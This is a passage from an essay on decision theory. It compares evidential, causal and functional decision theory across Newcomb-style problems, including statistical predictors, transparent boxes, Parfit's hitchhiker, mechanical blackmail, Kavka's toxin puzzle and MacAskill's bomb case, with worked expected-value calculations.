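An EDT agent who knew the colour of her own eyes would do the same. She could already work out that the opaque box was empty, so taking only that box would give her no further evidence about its contents. Neal makes this point about a similar story, in which the forecaster asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. For EDT and FDT agents to choose differently here, the predictor must use a trait that they can't observe in themselves, such as a gene variant. Suppose a gene has two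 equally common variants, and 99% of people with one variant take one box while 99% of people with the other take both. An EDT agent who doesn't know her variant will treat her choice as evidence of it and leave the $1,000, while an FDT agent will still take both boxes.

Levinstein and Soares also imagine that Death knows nothing about how the agent thinks and instead looks up her city in an appointment book that lists where each person will be. They argue that if the book is reliable, its entry still depends on her decision function, since it is "Damascus" only because her function returns "stay". On their view, a forecast can depend on the agent's function even if nobody has modelled her reasoning.

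A record of people's genes can also be a reliable guide to their choices, so reliability alone doesn't set the appointment book apart. Levinstein and Soares concede in a note that they need a more general theory of when a forecast depends on the agent's algorithm. They add that the agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. These are of limited help, because they can follow the same pattern whether a forecast is based on a gene or on a model built from a brain scan. Once you know the gene variant or everything in the scan, you learn nothing more about the forecast from her choice. The agent therefore also has to know how the forecast was made.

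### A predictor who only sometimes models you

A predictor could also combine methods. Suppose she uses an accurate model of the agent's reasoning with probability m, and otherwise relies on a hidden trait. Let t be the probability that the trait leads her to predict one-boxing. The trait doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent uses the same t for both options.

- One-boxing: m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × t × $1,000,000.
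- Two-boxing: (1 − m) × t × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The trait's contribution is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. One-boxing is better when m × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, when m is above 0.1%.

| How the predictor works | Overall accuracy | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait only | 99% | One box | Both boxes |
| Model 0.05% of the time, otherwise the same trait | 99% | One box | Both boxes |
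| Model 0.2% of the time, otherwise a coin toss | 50.1% | One box | One box |
| Coin toss only | 50% | Both boxes | Both boxes |

For an FDT agent, overall accuracy matters much less than where it comes from. If the predictor tosses a coin whenever she doesn't use the model, an m of 0.1% makes her right 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 of the time, which is 50.05%. This is the same threshold as for EDT, because all of her success beyond chance comes from modelling. (If the model is itself right only a proportion r of the time, m × (2r − 1) has to exceed 0.1%.)

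If the agent does not know the predictor's method, m can stand for her uncertainty about it. To take both boxes from a predictor with an excellent record, she would have to be at least 99.9% sure that it had not modelled her. With these prizes, an FDT agent will therefore take one box unless she has good evidence that the prediction was based on something like eye colour.

### Building a predictor from statistics

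Neal describes how somebody could build a predictor today. They would sort people into groups using ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy. One of his examples has just two groups, given here as numbers of people in a population of 1,000.

| | Would take one box | Would take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
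| Smaller group (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for the smaller group and two-boxing for the larger, she is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants her to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If she also forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger group, she is right about 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers.

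To get these figures, she has to find out how people in each group choose. Their answers to a hypothetical question might not match their real choices, so Neal has her trick a sample of people into believing that they face a predictor of a stated accuracy. If she finds that she can't achieve that accuracy, she repeats the test on new samples, lowering the stated accuracy each time until the claim is true.

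Finer groups should give better forecasts, but twenty yes-or-no facts would define more than a million groups, far too many to sample separately. Neal suggests a statistical model in which these facts and the choice interact only in pairs, which has 231 parameters. The predictor could use this model to sort people into a few bands by their estimated chance of one-boxing, and then measure how people in each band choose.

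Neal invented his proportions, but he thinks it "pretty much certain" that such a predictor would do substantially better than 50.05%, since groups differ in nearly every other habit. The closest thing to a test is an experiment in Shafir and Tversky's 1992 paper. They told 40 people that a computer program had forecast their choices from their earlier answers, most of them about prisoner's dilemmas. The program didn't exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar, but 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterward that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

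A participant must also believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to her. She knows many things about herself that the predictor doesn't, such as whether she has read Nozick's paper or has developed a headache while deliberating. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is right 70% of the time, and the participant has a trait unknown to the predictor and shared by a fifth of the population. If she starts with no idea how people with that trait choose, she should be only 56% confident that the prediction is right, whichever choice she makes. EDT still favours taking one box at 56%.

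Against this predictor, an FDT agent who regards her group as a fixed trait takes both boxes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that this undermines much of the case for the theory. A predictor only has to beat chance, and there are far more ways to do that without modelling the agent's reasoning than with it. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or might have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour. So FDT, he argues, recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of its motivation. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor had run a simulation.

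I think Demski's suggestion is better than MacAskill allows. People who hear that a predictor is right 99 times in 100 about a thoughtful choice may well picture her following their reasoning, as in the comparison with the two calculators. If they then learn that she only looked up where they were born, many might no longer want to leave the $1,000. Anyone who still wants to leave it has an intuition that supports EDT rather than FDT.

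### One forecast for everybody

Neal argues that nobody should take only one box when the predictor uses statistics about groups. He relies on an "impersonal" problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. She estimates what share of a population, such as the adults of Toronto, would take one box. If her estimate is more than half, she fills every participant's opaque box, and otherwise she leaves them all empty. Suppose the participants know only that the share is either 80% or 20%, and think the two equally likely.

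| | If 80% are one-boxers | If 20% are one-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | Full for everybody | Empty for everybody |
| One-boxers, per 100 people | 80 people get $1,000,000 | 20 people get $0 |
| Two-boxers, per 100 people | 20 people get $1,001,000 | 80 people get $1,000 |

A participant who considers herself typical should treat her choice as evidence of what most people do. Of the 100 one-boxers in the table, 80 find the million, so under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But only one of the two columns describes the real Toronto, and in either column the two-boxers end up $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. An evidential theorist therefore can't ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, which is her best-known argument, though she can still say that $800,000 is the right expectation for someone who doesn't know which column is real.

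Neal then returns to predictors who make a separate forecast for each person. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants go to different churches, read different books and eat different food. The predictor, who is right 80% of the time, might be using library records, restaurant bills or bowling scores. A participant couldn't list everything that might link her choice to the forecast. But if she did know all the links, Neal thinks, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the links are, she should take both even without knowing them.

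John Pollock made a similar argument about a participant who can pay $500 to learn which variant of a predictive gene she has. Pollock thought she should take both boxes whatever the test showed, so she should save her money and take both without testing. Ahmed replied that her act is evidence about what is in the box only until she takes the test, so it might be rational to take one box before the test and both after it. Neal isn't persuaded, because in a comparable version of the smoking lesion problem, EDT seems to recommend paying to find out whether you have the lesion and then smoking whatever you learn. He finds this clearly irrational.

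FDT's defenders can agree with Neal about library records and bowling scores, but Neal's argument is less convincing for a predictor who models the agent's reasoning. To learn everything that linked her choice to the predictor's forecast, the agent would have to learn the result of her own deliberation before finishing it.

Even in the impersonal problem, FDT's recommendation depends on how many of the people whose choices the predictor counts reason as the agent does. Suppose a share f of Toronto's adults would choose whatever her decision function returns. If 80% are one-boxers and all these people switched to two-boxing, the share of one-boxers would fall to 80% − f, which is below half only if f is more than 30%. The same threshold applies if 20% are one-boxers and these people switched to one-boxing, so in either case her output can affect the forecast only if f is more than 30%. But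 the million is worth so much more than the thousand that she should take one box if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that f is this large. She can take both boxes only if she is very confident that it isn't, and it isn't clear what would justify that confidence.

### When you may be the simulation

Neal makes an exception for a predictor who simulates people's thoughts. He argues that predictions based on group statistics could never be right 99.99% of the time, because a chance memory or a broken pencil lead can change someone's decision. To be that accurate, the predictor would have to measure the participant's brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and the room around her. Neal assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which such a simulation would be conscious. A person deliberating about the boxes would therefore not know whether she was the real participant or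 the simulation.

This changes the calculation under CDT. If she is the real participant, taking one box instead of two costs her $1,000, whatever the simulation chose. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000. Neither option dominates the other. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, the advantage of taking one box is

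½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

A CDT agent therefore takes one box, without supposing that anything affects the past. EDT also recommends one box, and with a nearly perfect simulation, the advantage under EDT is about $999,000. Neal explains that this is twice the advantage under CDT because two people are deliberating, and the benefits of their choices add up to $999,000 if both take one box instead of two.

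CDT favours one box whenever the agent thinks her chance of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001, so the chance can be far below one half. This threshold is almost the same as the 0.1% threshold for m, since in each case a small chance of controlling the million outweighs the near-certain loss of $1,000.

The argument requires the simulation to care about the real participant. If a participant cared only about herself, and expected that the predictor would switch her off whatever she chose if she were a simulation, she could ignore that possibility, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who has the real participant's thoughts and can't rule out being her. He also accepts that if a detailed simulation would not be conscious, a participant could conclude from her own consciousness that she was real. In that case, he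 would treat the simulation like a statistical forecast and take both boxes.

Neal suspects that nobody could simulate humans this well, since quantum physics rules out copying a physical state without disturbing it. An artificial intelligence running on a digital computer in an artificial environment would be easy to copy exactly. But he says it isn't clear that the right choice for such a participant is the same as for a human.

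If Neal is right, CDT and FDT agree more than the standard version of Newcomb's problem suggests. Both theories recommend taking two boxes when the predictor uses fixed traits and one box when the predictor runs a conscious simulation. They still disagree about predictors who follow the agent's reasoning without creating another conscious being. For example, a friend who knows how the agent argues might guess her choice by working through the arguments on paper. The agent can be sure that she isn't a simulation run by her friend, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT recommends taking one if the friend's guess depends even slightly on what the agent's decision function returns.

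The argument also gives the twins in the prisoner's dilemma no reason to cooperate. An agent unsure which one she was would still gain $1,000 for herself by defecting, whichever twin she was.

### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice has to change abruptly. Let S be a physical process, something like the lesion, that affects both whether people tend to take one box and whether the opaque box is full. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose S affects the opaque box only because another agent looks at S, sees who is going to take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill assumes that FDT would now recommend taking one box, although the only difference is that the influence of S passes through the agent's mind. There could also be any number of intermediate cases, in which the agent only partly understands what she is doing.

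But FDT doesn't recommend one-boxing just because an agent makes the forecast. It recommends taking both boxes from the eye-colour predictor, even though she is an agent. If S doesn't depend on what the participant's decision function returns, FDT's recommendation is the same whether or not somebody looks at S.

MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. Suppose S gradually becomes more complicated until it works much like a predictor modelling the participant. He argues that FDT must at some point switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and that it is very implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference.

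Any theory that compares expected values has switching points. EDT switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, for instance, and FDT switches when m passes 0.1%. These switches are harmless because the two options are worth almost the same near the threshold. It would be more worrying if subjunctive dependence were all or nothing, because a change in a few atoms could then move the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $999,000. CDT has a jump of this size too, when the predictor fills the box a moment after seeing the choice instead of a moment before it, but most people can see why that difference should matter. To avoid the jump, FDT's defenders need to show that dependence comes in degrees.

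### Whether two systems compute the same function

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it marks positive numbers there, both calculators compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, which we can interpret either way. The same would be true of an agent and a simulation of her, so FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and two under another.

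The example isn't enough to establish MacAskill's view that the problem would arise for any account of subjunctive dependence. Under either interpretation, a simple translation lets anyone who reads one display work out what the other shows. If we imagine that 6288 + 1048 had a different answer, we should also imagine different numbers on both displays. An FDT agent needs the forecast to vary with her output in a known way, and a change of notation doesn't affect that.

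He has a stronger argument. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes a function if its physical states correspond to the steps of the computation, and with enough ingenuity one can find such a correspondence almost anywhere. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. If she imagined that function giving a different output, she would have to imagine a different economy too, although the economy clearly has nothing to do with her choice of boxes.

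FDT's defenders could require the match to hold for other inputs too. The two calculators' displays still correspond if we enter a different sum into both, but an accidental match between the agent and the economy would almost certainly fail if we changed the boxes or prizes. This requirement would exclude most coincidences, though FDT's defenders would still have to specify how many inputs to consider and which translations to allow. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski says that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term for several related theories, so some of the vagueness was intentional. He also thinks that other theories face the same problems when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. A more recent post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), sketches a "pragmatic" version of FDT that tries to avoid having to say formally when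 two algorithms match.

MacAskill calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". This seems too harsh when the predictor runs an ordinary copy of the agent, since the copy and the agent compute the same thing on any reasonable interpretation. The criticism is fairer when the predictor relies on a mixture of the agent's character, habits and past behaviour.

### Causes of the decision procedure

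Traits such as genes and lesions can also influence how a person makes decisions. Neal describes a version of the smoking lesion problem in which everybody wants to smoke and has the same beliefs about smoking. The lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. A craving isn't evidence of the lesion in this version, so the tickle defence isn't available, and EDT seems to recommend giving up smoking, though Neal would smoke. An FDT agent has to decide whether the lesion depends on the output of a decision procedure that the lesion helped to install.

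Levinstein and Soares face a similar question in Murder Lesion, the case of the agent with a gun trained on a despot. They argue that it would be a mistake to draw an arrow from the lesion to her decision function. FDT(P, G) is a fixed mathematical function, and a lesion can't change what it returns for given inputs. The lesion can only affect which procedure the agent's brain runs, or whether she acts on the result.

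In their model, some people shoot or hold back automatically, and the lesion makes automatic shooting more likely. Everybody else does what FDT recommends, which is to shoot.

However, this model can't match the story's statistics if FDT recommends shooting. In the story, 80% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. The model gives these figures if people act automatically 90% of the time and FDT recommends holding back. If FDT recommends shooting instead, everybody who deliberates also shoots, and the figures become 90% and 20%. No other choice of numbers gives the original statistics either, so they would have to come from people who deliberate in some other way. The case for shooting may still be sound, but the agent can't assume that the statistics describe people who decide as she does.

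The same paper criticises CDT for its advice when the lesion and shooting are almost perfectly correlated. On Joyce's account, a CDT agent still shoots a quarter of the time. She nearly always misses, so she averages about −7.5, while an agent who never shot would get 0.

Levinstein and Soares reach a different conclusion about Psychopath Button, a case Andy Egan published in 2007. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and she very much wants to live. A CDT agent treats whether she is a psychopath as fixed. On Joyce's account, the more confident she is that she will press, the more reason she has not to, so she ends up with at most a small chance of pressing.

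An FDT agent doesn't press the button. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath consists in what a person would do in various circumstances, which depends on her decision function. If her function returned "press", she would be a psychopath. They accept that people are born psychopaths or not, and that pressing a button can't change this. But on their account, the condition she was born with depends on her function's output, just as a forecast made before her birth would.

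In Murder Lesion, the agent treats the cause as fixed, whereas in Psychopath Button she lets it vary with her output. This is consistent if a lesion is a piece of tissue and psychopathy is a pattern of behaviour. But the decision then depends on what "psychopath" means, and the button may work by a different definition. It might kill people who have a brain abnormality that usually makes people callous. In that case, the agent should treat the abnormality like the lesion and estimate her risk from how common it is, so she might press if it was rare enough. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in a note that one could model the case this way. The agent therefore needs to know what the button detects and whether that depends on her decision function.

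### How similar is similar enough

People are never exact copies of each other, and most predictors have only a rough idea of how someone thinks. Levinstein and Soares want the output of a "decent but imperfect approximation" of an agent to vary with the agent's output. They admit, however, that no full theory of similarity between functions exists yet.

A theory would at least have to give the agent a probability, s, that another player's choice depends on her output, so that he does whatever she does. Suppose that otherwise his choice is unrelated to hers. With the twins' prizes, an FDT agent should cooperate if s is above 0.1%, so a very rough theory would be enough. With the payoffs that Hofstadter offered his friends, the threshold for a single pair is one third if unrelated players always defect and one half if they always cooperate, so an agent who could say only that the other player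 was "fairly similar" wouldn't know what to do.

She can't find s just by counting how often players' choices match, because players who nearly always defect will usually match even if their choices are unrelated. As with the eye-colour predictor, she also needs to know what produces the matches.

The answer may also depend on where an imperfect model goes wrong. Suppose a predictor models the agent's first reactions very well but leaves out the arguments she thinks of later. If a different first reaction would have changed her decision, it would have changed the forecast too. But if she changes her mind because of an argument that isn't in the model, the forecast stays the same. Ahmed suspects that the participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment thought the program worked by detecting their initial inclinations. If so, they could have noticed those inclinations themselves, and taking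 both boxes would have been rational under EDT as well as CDT. Neal sees little reason to think the participants believed the program worked this way.

A model of this kind creates a difficulty for FDT. The agent may start out wanting both boxes and decide to take only one after considering what her decision function controls. If the predictor's model stops before that step, the reasoning that persuades her to leave the $1,000 has no effect on the forecast. She should then take both boxes, even if the model accurately describes almost everything else about how she thinks. A measure of overall resemblance would miss this, so FDT needs a way to determine whether the reasoning that settles her choice also occurs in the model, or at least affects its output.

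## Whether to keep to a policy after seeing the outcome

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor has done. Suppose instead that she can see the million before she chooses. Nothing can take it away from her now, and leaving the other $1,000 behind would make her $1,000 poorer. Functional decision theorists still think she should leave the $1,000. They rely on a further intuition, that you should act as you would have committed to acting beforehand, even when you can see that doing so now makes you worse off.

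### A ride out of the desert

This intuition is most appealing in a case from Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver has no way to enforce the agreement, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she reaches the city, should she pay?

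A CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying, since the ride is over. An EDT agent also sees nothing to gain. She already knows that she is in the city, so paying would only be evidence that she had lost $1,000. But both agents can foresee in the desert that they wouldn't pay in the city, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them to die.

An FDT agent pays. If the driver recognises honest and dishonest promises equally well, somebody who would pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while somebody who would not pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

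### Two full boxes

In 2006, Gary Drescher described the version of Newcomb's problem that Topper simulated, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000. The agent arrives and sees both boxes full. Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes here.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the same problem the hitchhiker faces. The driver and the predictor each provide something worth about $1 million to people they expect to give up $1,000 afterward. With the figures above, the two problems match exactly.

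| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable forecast, and she keeps the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Favourable forecast, and she gives up the $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Unfavourable forecast | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each figure on the right is $1,001,000 more than the one beside it, and adding the same amount to every outcome can't change which choice is best. (The last row assumes that an agent who sees an empty box at least takes the $1,000.)

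Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer the two problems differently because of how the problems are described. The hitchhiker's story draws attention to dying in the desert, while the other draws attention to money left on a table. A hitchhiker who refused to pay would also be betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that are so sensitive to framing.

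That conclusion could weaken their own side as much as the other. A reader of Schwarz's blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* devised a case without the rescue or the promise, and Schwarz restated it. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday she asks him to give $9 back, though she can't make him. She convinces him that before paying him, she worked out what FDT would recommend if she later made this request. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have paid him only $10. According to FDT, Fred should return the $9, because that policy leaves him with $11 instead of $10. But he already has the $20 and would keep all of it by refusing. Anyone who would pay the driver but not Alice is probably moved by gratitude or honesty rather than a general belief in keeping to policies.

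### How an FDT agent ignores what she sees

After seeing that the box is full, CDT and EDT agents update their probabilities, so the box is full in every hypothetical they consider. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000, and taking only that box is worth $1,000,000.

An FDT agent responds by setting a different variable. Her graph has one node for her decision function's output when she sees a full box and another for when she sees an empty one. On seeing a full box, she sets the first node but treats the box's contents as still open in her calculation. Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if she sees an empty one, and suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

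- If her output is "one box", the box is full 99% of the time and she gets $1,000,000. In the other 1% of cases it is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $990,000 + $10q.
- If her output is "two boxes", the box is full only 1% of the time, and she gets $1,001,000. In the other 99% it is empty, and she again gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $10,010 + $990q.

(The 2017 paper misprints the $10,010.) One-boxing is far better whatever q is. If she is certain to take both boxes on seeing an empty one, q is 1, so one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

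Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this case includes the condition that the agent sees a full box, but their calculation leaves it out. If they had kept it, the box would be full in both hypotheticals, and two-boxing would win by $1,000. So their recommendation to one-box depends on dropping that condition. When the agent considers taking both boxes, she gives 99% of the weight to the box being empty, even though she can see the million dollars in it.

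Schwarz points out that this is odd, because in most of the situations the agent considers when she evaluates taking both full boxes, she never gets the chance to take them. FDT therefore can't just be CDT with unusual beliefs about what would happen if she acted differently, since it is trivially true that if she took both full boxes, she would take both full boxes. An FDT agent instead asks what would happen if her function had a certain output for a certain observation, including in cases where she never makes that observation.

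### Three arguments for leaving the money

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking only one box when both are full, starting with precommitment. CDT and EDT agents who knew about the transparent game in advance would bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Binding yourself takes foresight and often resources, while an FDT agent gets the same benefit without binding itself.

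As with the opaque box, a causal decision theorist can reply that binding yourself beforehand helps cause the forecast, while a free choice afterwards doesn't. She might add that CDT agents can protect themselves by committing now to act like FDT agents in all future problems. In the exchange MIRI published, Soares argues that this protection is incomplete. He describes a researcher who has a copy of a wealthy AI system's source code and could release a virus that would cost him and the system $150 million each. The system can stop the damage only by paying him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides, the system can modify itself.

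A CDT system doesn't use its chance to modify itself to make sure it would refuse to pay. The researcher makes his forecast from the old code, so the modification can't affect it, and if he released the virus anyway, refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An FDT system refuses to pay whether or not it can modify itself, so he has no reason to threaten it.

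Soares admits that this wouldn't persuade a committed CDT agent, because CDT is internally consistent. He offers it to people still deciding which theory to believe. It has some force for them because it shows that CDT agents can't always fix their problem by planning ahead.

The argument from the value of information relies on the idea in economics that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full, much as she would pay not to look in Optional Newcomb. An FDT agent would not, because seeing the money doesn't change what she does.

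This is a good objection to EDT but has little force against CDT, since a CDT agent takes both boxes with or without a blindfold. The economic principle also has an exception, because information can hurt you when other people know you have it and respond to what they expect you to do with it. Someone whom others can trust to ignore the information avoids this harm. The argument therefore shows that it is useful to be such a person, but does not settle whether ignoring the information is rational.

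Yudkowsky and Soares think that the other two arguments are persuasive because of the argument from utility. FDT agents almost always see a full box, while CDT and EDT agents almost always see an empty one. Of the people who would take both boxes after seeing them full, 99 in 100 never see them full, and in the hitchhiker's version many such agents die in the desert.

But this argument is weaker than the same argument for the opaque box. When the box was opaque, the agent could compare herself with everyone who faced the same closed box, and those who took only that box were richer. Now she can see that the box is full. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000 and those who take one leave with $1,000,000. One-boxers do better only if she also counts people who see an empty box, and the dispute is about whether she should count them when she already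 knows she isn't one of them.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

An FDT agent will also keep to a policy after it has failed to serve its purpose. In Mechanical Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and even she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program then notifies the agent by letter.

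CDT and EDT agents pay when the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she blackmails them. Both would happily have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent refuses, so a perfect predictor never sends her a letter. (The termite letter in XOR Blackmail is different, because a CDT agent ignores that one too.)

Now suppose the blackmailer makes mistakes. She always recognises people who will pay, but with probability e she wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse will pay. A policy of paying then costs $1,000 every time, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better as long as e is below 0.1%.

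| Chance of wrongly forecasting payment | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pays |

(Yudkowsky and Soares write that she pays at 0.011%, but they must mean 0.11%.) In the second row, some FDT agents do receive letters. Each can work out that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She refuses anyway, because agents with that policy lose less on average.

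The bottom row shows that FDT agents sometimes give in to threats. A predictor who is wrong about one refuser in 100 is more than accurate enough for an FDT agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem, but she can still blackmail that agent successfully. An agent should also pay a blackmailer who ignores the forecast and threatens everybody, because refusing would not prevent the threat. This gives a clever blackmailer a reason to become someone who ignores forecasts.

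Schwarz describes a case in which you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer just $1, and you know that nothing similar will ever happen to you again. Under FDT, you should refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough at predicting who would pay, because you probably wouldn't have received the threat if you were someone who refuses. Schwarz finds this insane because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option. He concedes that he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept.

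A reader correctly objected in 2022 that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. For example, if ruin would cost $100,000, refusing to pay $1 is better only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz answered, also correctly, that his point stands for any blackmailer who is that reliable.

### The toxin puzzle and its successors

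The idea that a good plan can justify an act that is no longer useful is older than FDT. The philosopher Gregory Kavka came to it from nuclear deterrence, in which a country may want to intend a retaliation that it would have no reason to carry out. In his 1983 puzzle, a billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will already be in your account by the afternoon, and you are free to change your mind about drinking.

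Kavka thought that a rational person couldn't collect the money. She would know that by the afternoon she would have no reason to drink the toxin, and nobody can intend to do something they know they won't do. David Gauthier, whose view of dispositions Parfit attacked, answered that she can form the intention and that it is then rational to drink. On his view, she should choose the action that makes her life go best among those compatible with her commitment. The hitchhiker is in a very similar position, since the driver is testing whether she intends to pay.

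Gauthier's 1994 paper "Assure and Threaten", which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT, limits this to cases where, roughly, you expect to do better by continuing with a plan than you would have expected to do without ever adopting it. Gauthier would have you drink the toxin, because you would still be far better off than someone who never intended to. But someone who carries out a threat after it has failed to deter anybody usually isn't better off for having made it, so he would have her stop.

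Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 has no such limit. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) · u(w, π).

Here w is a way the world might be, u(w, π) is how well things go in w if she follows π, and P(w) is the probability she gave w *before* observing anything. She does not recalculate after the observation, so she carries out the failed threat if the best policy included it.

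In Meacham's cohesive decision theory, a similar view from academic philosophy, the agent keeps to whatever she would have bound herself to at the start of her life. The choice of starting point can matter because, by causal standards, a binding made at birth would not affect a forecast made before she was born, just as the AI system's change to itself did not affect the researcher's old copy of its code.

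Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed two earlier proposals that FDT closely resembles: the one in Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory.

### The bomb

The best-known objection to keeping to a policy is a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a live bomb in the left box, and if you take that box you will certainly burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to forecast your choice. She put a bomb in the left box if and only if she forecast that you would take the right one. She left a note explaining that she forecast you would take the right box and therefore put in the bomb. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. You are the last person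 in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

FDT recommends taking Left. If your function's output had been "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100. As a policy, taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while taking Right almost always costs $100. Right is therefore the better policy only if you value survival at more than $10²⁶, about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. On any normal valuation of a life, an FDT agent takes Left even after seeing the bomb there, while CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100.

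MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends, and says it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory should agree, because there is no uncertainty left to average over. Someone might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything. MacAskill answers that you are certain of whatever counts as your evidence, and that a similar principle would cover cases of near certainty.

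*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, an online reply to MacAskill, addresses this case first. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, much of the criticism of FDT concerns recommendations of this kind.

### What the simulation saw

A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that it matters whether the simulated agent also saw a bomb, which MacAskill does not specify. If the simulation saw an empty left box, it would take Left. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made her one mistake. The agent's response to seeing a bomb did not affect the prediction, so even an updateless agent takes Right and lives.

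The objection therefore needs a simulation that saw the bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* makes this explicit by including a forecast of what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. But then you can't tell whether you are the real agent or the simulation. A purely selfish agent could still reason that she should take Right, because Left will burn her if she is real, and nothing matters if she is the simulation, which will end as soon as she chooses. The commenter thinks that updateless decision theory can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because its agents value whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". He sees this as a problem for applying the theory to humans, who plausibly care about themselves in that way, but less of a problem for designing an AI.

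Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. That is true, but she didn't bind herself, and the two commenters eventually agreed that she could then rationally take Right.

### Judging a choice by its odds

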